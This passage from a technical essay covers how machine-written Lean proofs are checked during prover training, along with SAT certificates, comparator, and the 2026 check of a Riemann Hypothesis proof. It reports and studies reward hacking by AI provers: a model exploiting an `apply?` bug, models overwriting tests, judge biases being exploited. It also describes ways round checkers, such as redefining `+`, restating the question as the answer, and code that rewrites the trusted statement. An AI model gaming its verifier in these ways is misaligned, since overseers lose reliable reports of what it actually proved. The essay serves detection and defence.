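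Amplification by training seems the more likely explanation. People rarely leave `apply?` in a finished proof, and hardly anyone would combine it with an unnecessary use of cardinals, so the model can't have seen many examples in human-written Lean. Yet the pattern was common enough in its output for DeepSeek to mention it as a characteristic. There is no direct evidence, because nobody has published how often the model used the trick before reinforcement learning. Someone with the intermediate versions of the model could settle the question with Zhang's method, by sampling each version on the same theorems, accepting every proof that the old harness accepted, and counting the bogus ones. The bogus share should rise across versions if training amplified the trick and stay constant if sampling explains it.

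### How a false lemma spreads

A bogus proof of a benchmark problem costs one point on a scoreboard. It does more harm in a system that stores accepted theorems as lemmas for later use. Suppose a verifier wrongly accepts the following claim about natural numbers, with `sorry` standing in for the bogus proof:

```lean
theorem cancel (a b : ℕ) : a - b + b = a := by
  sorry

theorem disaster : False := by
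  have h := cancel 0 1
  omega
```

The claim looks harmless and is true for integers. For natural numbers, 0 − 1 + 1 is 1, so the case a = 0 and b = 1 states that 1 = 0, from which any statement can be proved. The proof of `disaster` is correct, given the lemma. A verifier that checks only new proofs and accepts stored lemmas without checking them will therefore pass any theorem that cites the lemma.

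A lemma with a bad proof does less damage if it happens to be true, because the theorems built on it are then also true, though unproved. But a false lemma can close goals that no true lemma could, so a prover rewarded for acceptance will tend to cite the false one more often.

Even rare errors accumulate when proofs build on one another. If 1% of stored lemmas had bad proofs, independently of each other, a theorem that relied on 50 stored lemmas, directly or indirectly, would have a 39% chance of relying on at least one with a bad proof.

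Developers can trace this kind of contamination if they keep the complete proofs, because Lean's axiom listing follows every citation. The listing stops being informative if the system saves time by storing lemmas with `sorry` in place of their proofs, since every later theorem, good or bad, then depends on `sorryAx`. For statements that nobody has proved yet, Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend the keyword `proof_wanted`, which has Lean check that a statement is well formed without adding it to the environment, so no later proof can cite it.

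Contaminated training data are harder to clean up than a contaminated library. Deleting a bad lemma from a library causes Lean to flag every theorem that cites it. But a model that has already learned from a bad proof doesn't change after the proof is deleted from its training set, and it may also have written proofs used to train the next model.

A small amount of cheating in the training examples can be enough for a model to learn it. Gupta and Joshi describe a coding experiment in which models cheated by overwriting the tests. Six models first learned from examples of another model's work, 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. Of eight models that skipped the examples, two also learned to cheat, but their performance only levelled off. Removing the cheating examples beforehand prevented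 the inherited cheating. These numbers come from code and may not carry over to proofs, but 1.2% of OProver's collection would be about 82,000 proofs.

### Telling exploitation from learning

The acceptance rate rises whether or not the model is learning the checker's mistakes, so developers need a second, stricter check, which is practical to run on a sample of the accepted proofs. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting true performance next to the training reward, and measuring both error rates on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training. If the share of accepted proofs that fail the stricter check grows, the model is learning to make mistakes that the original checker accepts, but if the share stays level, as in Zhang's runs, the model is probably just making its usual mistakes.

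Repetition is another warning sign. A prover that is learning mathematics should use different arguments for different theorems, whereas one that exploits a bug needs the same ingredient each time, such as `Cardinal.toNat` in a problem about grids of numbers. A lemma that suddenly appears in proofs from unrelated fields is therefore suspicious. However, all 55 wrong programs on the most persistent of Zhang's leaky tasks were different. Proofs that ignore most of a theorem's assumptions are also worth checking, although the cause may be a badly translated statement.

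Reading a sample of the proofs works best when the reader is much stronger than the prover. In a follow-up experiment, Zhang asked large models to tell correct programs from incorrect ones among those that had passed the leaky tests. Given one correct and one incorrect program from a small model, GPT-5.6 would have ranked the correct one higher about 96% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored about 89%, but only 62% on programs it had written itself. Another large model, MiMo-v2.5-Pro, did about as badly on DeepSeek's programs, so the difficulty seems to come from the programs rather than from DeepSeek favoring its own work.

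A model that doesn't exploit its checker early in training may still do so later. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers planted eight biases in a judge. Models began to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 steps and never found the other two. In another study, models tried to overwrite their tests, failed, went back to solving the problems, and later tried again and succeeded. They returned to cheating most readily when they could rarely earn rewards honestly, which is normal for a prover working on hard theorems.

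## How generated proofs are checked in practice

People were checking machine-written proofs long before language models produced any. Lean separates the untrusted prover from a small checker for mathematics in general, and the same separation is routine in SAT solving, a much narrower field.

### Certificates from SAT and SMT solvers

A SAT solver takes a list of conditions on true-or-false variables and looks for values that satisfy all of them. Chip designers use SAT solvers to search for faults. If the solver finds suitable values, anyone can confirm them by substitution. If it reports that none exist, there are no values to check, and the answer could be wrong because the solver is a large, heavily optimised program that could have bugs. Modern solvers can therefore write a log of the steps behind this answer, called a certificate, for a separate program to check.

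Take four conditions on two variables:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

No values of x and y satisfy all four conditions, and a two-line log shows this. The first line adds the condition "x". To test it, the checker supposes that x is false. Condition 1 then forces y to be true and condition 2 forces y to be false, which is impossible, so x must be true. The second line is a contradiction, which the checker confirms because, with x true, condition 3 forces y to be true and condition 4 forces it to be false.

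The checker can verify each step in the solver's log without information about how the solver found it. In a format called LRAT, the log also names the earlier conditions that each step uses, so the checker doesn't have to search for them. LRAT checkers are simple enough that researchers have written some and proved them correct in proof assistants. If a bug leads the solver to a wrong answer, the log should fail the check, which tells users not to rely on that answer.

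The drawback of proof logs is their size. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a SAT solver to show that every two-colouring of the whole numbers up to 7,825 gives the same colour to some a, b and c with a² + b² = c². Their log took up about 200 terabytes, over 3,000 times as much as the exported proof of the Riemann Hypothesis.

Lean's `bv_decide` tactic turns a statement about fixed-width binary numbers into a SAT problem, sends it to an outside solver, and checks the solver's certificate with a program that Lean users have proved correct. Lean runs this program as compiled code for speed, so the proof depends on the compiler, as with `native_decide`. According to The Lean Language Reference, Lean has recorded each such computation as its own axiom since version 4.29.0. A list of forbidden axiom names therefore goes out of date.

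SMT solvers extend SAT solvers to arithmetic, arrays, text strings and statements about all values of a variable. Their proof logs must cover every arithmetic step and simplification as well as the true-or-false reasoning. Some solvers, such as cvc5, can produce detailed proofs for many problems, but coverage is less complete for areas such as nonlinear arithmetic, floating-point numbers and strings. The solvers also have no common proof format. Program verifiers such as Dafny normally accept the answer of the SMT solver Z3 without checking a proof. A model trained on Dafny's verdicts could therefore learn to exploit a bug in Z3, and no kernel would catch the result.

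### Lean's levels of checking

The Lean Language Reference sets out four levels of checking, and the right one depends on who wrote the proof. An honest author may make mistakes but isn't trying to get around Lean, while a malicious one may exploit bugs or mislead the reader. The reference puts all unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category, so practically every attempt in a training run belongs there.

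The most basic check is compilation. If a file compiles without errors or warnings, the kernel has accepted a proof of the theorem from whatever the file defines and imports. This catches unfinished steps, an explicit `sorry` in the theorem, and accidental bugs in tactics. It misses a `sorry` in an imported lemma, and it is unreliable if someone has declared a false axiom.

Listing the axioms closes those two gaps. But the list describes what Lean has stored, and a metaprogram can store a theorem without sending it to the kernel. Lean also lets a file change its own syntax, so a dishonest author could alter the output of `#print axioms`. This level of checking therefore assumes that the file's author is honest.

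lean4checker replays compiled files through the kernel. This catches theorems that skipped the kernel during compilation, as well as faults in Lean's record-keeping, which can occur when Lean processes several proofs in parallel. By default, the tool saves time by assuming that the imported libraries are correct. With the option `--fresh`, it replays them too.

Replay assumes that the compiled files are well formed, which was the weakness behind Hanson's fake proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. It also can't tell whether a statement means what it appears to mean. Rute (2025), in *A better Lean checker*, gave an example that comes down to two lines:

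```lean
local instance : Add Nat := ⟨Nat.mul⟩
theorem foo : 1 + 0 = 0 := by rfl
```

The top line makes `+` mean multiplication. The theorem then states that 1 × 0 = 0, which is true, so the kernel correctly accepts it. The file also compiles and passes the axiom listing and lean4checker, and Lean still displays the theorem as `1 + 0 = 0`.

SafeVerify would catch this file because it compares the submission with a reference file. But like lean4checker, it assumes that the compiled files are well formed.

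The strictest level uses comparator, which the Lean FRO developed for the AI Mathematical Olympiad, a series of competitions on the website Kaggle. The person checking the proof writes a trusted file, Challenge, which contains the statement with `sorry` as its proof. The prover supplies a file, Solution, with a theorem of the same name. Reservoir's *Comparator*, the tool's page in Lean's package registry, describes the steps:

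1. Comparator builds both files in a sandbox, which limits where their code can write.
2. It exports the compiled results to text, also in a sandbox.
3. It checks that every definition used in the statement is the same in both files.
4. It checks that the proof uses only the permitted axioms.
5. It replays the exported proof through Lean's kernel and, if the user asks for it, through nanoda.

Rute's file fails at step 3, because `+` in the trusted file still means addition. The following table shows the lowest level that catches each kind of problem:

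| Problem | Lowest level that catches it |
|---|---|
| Unfinished step or `sorry` in the theorem itself | Compilation, if the harness reads warnings |
| `sorry` in an imported lemma, or an invented axiom | Axiom listing |
| Theorem stored without a kernel check | Replay |
| Changed meaning of `+` | SafeVerify or comparator |
| Corrupted object in a compiled file | Comparator |
| Bug in the official kernel only | Comparator with a second kernel |
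| Trusted statement that doesn't match the original problem | None |

Even comparator is reliable only if Lean's logic is sound, the sandbox is secure, comparator itself works correctly, and the kernels don't all share a bug. Reservoir's instructions already include a workaround for a vulnerability affecting the sandbox, which Linux 7.1 is due to fix.

Comparator also assumes that the Solution file has not already been compiled in the same environment, because compiling runs the prover's code, which could rewrite the trusted statement. A training harness can easily break this assumption by compiling every attempt and then running comparator on the successful ones in the same folder. The strict check needs a separate machine, or at least a fresh environment, with its own clean copy of the statement.

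Comparator also can't judge an answer that the prover has to fill in. Reservoir gives this example (with a shorter name here):

```lean
def answer : Prop := sorry
theorem challenge : RiemannHypothesis ↔ answer := sorry
```

Suppose a problem asks a prover to define `answer` and prove that it is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. The intended definition is `True` or `False`, but a prover can instead define `answer` as `RiemannHypothesis` and prove that the hypothesis is equivalent to itself. Comparator accepts this, so Reservoir tells users to have a person or another program check every filled-in definition. Competition problems that ask for a value have the same form, and a prover trained on them could learn to repeat the question as the answer. Requiring a plain numeral, or the word `True` or `False`, would block the simplest versions of this trick.

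### When to use the strictest level

An earlier edition of The Lean Language Reference recommended comparator only for high-risk cases, such as proof marketplaces and competitions with large rewards. A later edition adds "unaligned AI" (AI whose aims differ from those of its users) to the examples and also recommends turning on external checkers. The addition makes sense, but a prover can be a risk without hostile aims, as DeepSeek's was when it simply produced whatever its harness had rewarded.

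Comparator's documented steps suggest that it would have rejected those proofs, although Ammanamanchi and colleagues claim that it would not have addressed the `apply?` bug behind them. If Lean dropped the theorem, as they describe, the export would have lacked a theorem with the required name, and the check would have failed at step 3. If the theorem existed but depended on `sorryAx`, as in Bodla and Yang's runs, it would have failed at step 4.

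This is an inference from the documentation, which doesn't mention `apply?`. Comparator also may not run on a version as old as Lean 4.9.0. The claim is true in a narrower sense, because comparator wouldn't have restored Lean's missing error message, and anyone who relied on error messages alone would still have accepted the proofs.

### Checking the Riemann Hypothesis

The check of Alpöge's proof in November 2026 used most of these methods on an AI-written proof that nobody could read in full. The size of the library, about 17 million lines, made little difference to the question that only people can answer, which is whether the final theorem states the Riemann Hypothesis. That statement takes up only a few lines in Mathlib, where it is a definition named `RiemannHypothesis`.

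The Riemann hypothesis, as stated in Lean, is that every complex zero s of the zeta function has real part 1/2, except the well-understood zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The definition also excludes s = 1, because the zeta function has no value at 1 in ordinary mathematics but must be given one in Lean.

Loeffler and Stoll, not Alpöge, wrote this definition. They published their formal statement of the hypothesis in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), 16 months before he released his proof. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), two independent comparison tools confirmed that his theorem matched Mathlib's definition exactly. This rules out his or Claude's having proved an easier statement under the same name.

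A reader still has to trust Mathlib's definition of `riemannZeta`. One way to test the definition is to derive consequences that don't mention it. For example, Jeffrey Lagarias showed in 2002 that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to an inequality about the divisors of whole numbers. According to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), Sutherland looked into whether the new proof could be used to prove equivalent statements.

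The remaining checks concerned the proof. Sutherland's log covers five main theorems, including versions of the hypothesis for a wider family called Dirichlet L-functions. All five depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. The joint statement by the Lean and Mathlib communities certifies only the original hypothesis.

Dozens of people compiled the library without errors. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that a rebuild on a machine with no network connection reproduced the exported proof byte for byte. The match shows that the file the checkers examined came from the published source. It doesn't rule out a trick in the source, because such a trick would produce the same file on every machine.

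The kernels guarded against such tricks. According to Sutherland's log, con-leche took only 3 minutes 15 seconds. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo compiled the library separately. In his run, nanoda accepted 1,484,729 declarations (the definitions and theorems that make up the proof), according to TecnoAndroid's *Ipotesi di Riemann, la dimostrazione con Claude passa i test Lean*. By 22 November the official kernel had accepted each module individually but was still checking the complete export.

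Mint (2026), citing the joint statement, reports that the checkers worked on an "inert" export, which is also how comparator guards against code hidden in the Lean files.

The Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether to award its million-dollar prize for the Riemann hypothesis. Its rules require that a proof be published in a suitable outlet, that at least two years pass after publication, and that mathematicians generally accept the proof. A Lean check doesn't replace any of these requirements. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing* (2026) reported in December that Martin Bridson, the institute's president, told the BBC the rules "were drawn up in a pre-AI era".

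The Clay Mathematics Institute's website still listed the Riemann hypothesis as "Unsolved" on 22 November. According to HeadTopics' *クレイ数学研究所、リーマン予想の解決を認め進行中問題へ移行*, the institute has since moved it to a list of "Active problems". That summary is weak evidence because it credits the proof to Michael Atiyah, who died in 2019.

The delay does not mean the institute has found a fault. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called the proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" and added that no human understands it yet. A checker can determine whether a proof is correct even if no one understands why the theorem is true.

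### What a verified checker still assumes

Mint reports that, according to the joint statement, a second checker, con-ron, has the same kind of correctness proof as con-leche. ENTER.CO says nanoda has one too, which is almost certainly a mistake, because nanoda accepted a proof of `False` in August.

A correctness proof can show either that a checker follows Lean's rules or that every theorem the checker accepts is true. The first kind of proof is useful against programming errors but wouldn't help if the rules themselves led to a contradiction. The joint statement presents the proofs for con-leche and con-ron as an answer to worries about Lean's logic, and only the second kind could address those worries.

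Proving that a checker for all of Lean's logic never accepts `False` requires an assumption from outside that logic. Such a proof would show that the logic is consistent, and Gödel showed that a consistent system of this strength can't prove its own consistency.

The usual way around this is to interpret Lean's types as sets. Carneiro did so by assuming standard set theory and infinitely many inaccessible cardinals, which are infinite sizes so large that the standard axioms can't prove they exist. A correctness proof for a checker has to assume something comparable or cover only part of Lean's logic. Few mathematicians expect this assumption to lead to a contradiction, so a kernel bug is a much greater worry.

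The practical assumptions matter more. A correctness proof is about the source code, but a computer runs the compiled version, so the compiler, runtime and hardware also have to work correctly. Selsam's counter overflow, for example, was a fault in Lean's runtime. The code that reads the export file also has to reconstruct the right theorem, unless the correctness proof covers that step.

Finally, another program has to check the correctness proof. The Lean Kernel Arena includes con-leche among its test proofs, and its *Checker "kiota"* shows that kiota, a kernel written from scratch in Rust, accepted it in 2.65 minutes. A fault that made kiota accept a bad correctness proof would do harm only if con-leche also had a fault that the proof wrongly ruled out.

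Lean4lean is further from this goal. Its developers have proved parts of the kernel correct, but the project outline on Reservoir lists a file of conjectures about Lean's typing rules and another of axioms about functions they can't inspect in Lean. Lean4lean can check all of Mathlib, and its first published version ran 20% to 50% slower than the official kernel. For now, it is mainly useful as another implementation to compare with, rather than as a verified one.

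### What a training loop can afford

People spent days on one attempted proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, but a training run produces hundreds of thousands of attempts, most of them wrong. For example, a run with 200 steps, 64 theorems per step and 32 attempts per theorem produces 409,600 attempts. If 5% of them compile, the run yields 20,480 accepted proofs. If each attempt takes 10 seconds to compile, 64 workers need about 18 hours to get through all the attempts.

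Listing a proof's axioms adds almost no time to compiling it, so a harness can do this for every attempt that compiles. A full replay takes much longer because it also checks everything the proof imports. On the Lean Kernel Arena, kiota took 36.8 minutes to check Mathlib. At that speed, replaying Mathlib separately for each of the 20,480 accepted proofs would take 523 days.

Developers can save nearly all of this time by sharing each replay of Mathlib among many proofs. Comparator accepts a list of theorem names, so it can check many theorems in one run. With 500 proofs in each batch, the example takes 41 batches and about 25 hours, plus the time to check the proofs themselves. If a batch fails, the harness can keep splitting it in half and rerunning the check until it finds the proof responsible. Alternatively, the harness can replay Mathlib once and check only the new proofs against that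 trusted copy, but the prover's code must have no way to change the copy.

The timing of the strict check depends on the training method. In expert iteration, the model doesn't change until the end of a round, so developers can check every accepted proof before the next round of training. In reinforcement learning, the reward changes the model within minutes. If a strict check finds a bad proof an hour later, developers can undo the update only by going back to an earlier version of the model.

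Checking a random sample takes even less effort, and it works well once an exploit is common. If 1% of accepted proofs use the exploit, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only 0.1% use it, the chance is 26%, so random sampling is most likely to miss an exploit while it is still rare and easiest to stop.

GRPO offers a way to choose better. Because a lone acceptance gets such a large advantage, a mistake there does far more damage than one in a group with many acceptances. A harness could check every lone acceptance strictly before updating the model, and only a sample of the rest. A working schedule might look like this:

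| Check | Which attempts | When |
|---|---|---|
| Compilation and axiom listing | All | Before the reward |
| Statement match and replay | Lone acceptances in a group | Before the update |
| Statement match and replay with a second kernel | Random sample of other acceptances | Within hours |
| Replay with every available kernel | All proofs kept as training data | Before reuse |
| Replay with patched kernels | All stored proofs | After each soundness fix |

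Stricter checks can also raise b. On the Arena, kiota ran for 7.28 minutes on a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations and returned no verdict, although checkers are supposed to accept that proof. It is safer to leave such an attempt out of the update and try another kernel than to count it as a rejection.

The strict check helps only if its kernels are up to date. The fake disproof of Collatz passed comparator until Lean's developers fixed the kernel. Developers who keep an old version of Mathlib to avoid wrong rejections don't need to keep an old kernel too. *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains that Lean can export finished proofs for a separate program to verify. A newer kernel can therefore check proofs from an older Lean, if it can still read the export.

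Exports also make it much faster to recheck stored proofs after a bug is found. Sutherland's nanoda run and Rubinstein's count of declarations together imply a speed of roughly 900 declarations per second on 80 threads. At that speed, nanoda could recheck the 6.86 million proofs in OProver's collection in a little over two hours if each were a single declaration of average difficulty, and in less than a day if they were ten times as hard. Compiling them again at 10 seconds each would take 64 workers 12 days, and many would probably fail on a newer Mathlib for reasons unrelated to the bug.

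Storage isn't a serious obstacle. The export of the Riemann proof averages about 41 kilobytes per declaration, so 6.86 million declarations would take up about 285 GB, which fits on one ordinary disk. This estimate is rough because automated tactics can produce very large proofs.

Laboratories disclose little about how they check proofs, and none appears to have said publicly that it runs comparator or a second kernel on the proofs it accepts during training. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* gives the most detailed public account of a strict grader. DeepSeek described the `apply?` exploit as a bug only after people outside the company had questioned the proofs. The Gobble-Prover models of October 2026 still relied on Lean 4.26, which predates all the soundness fixes of July and August. The models may not have exploited any of those bugs,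 since doing so requires unusual code. Their developers could find out by replaying the accepted proofs through a current kernel.
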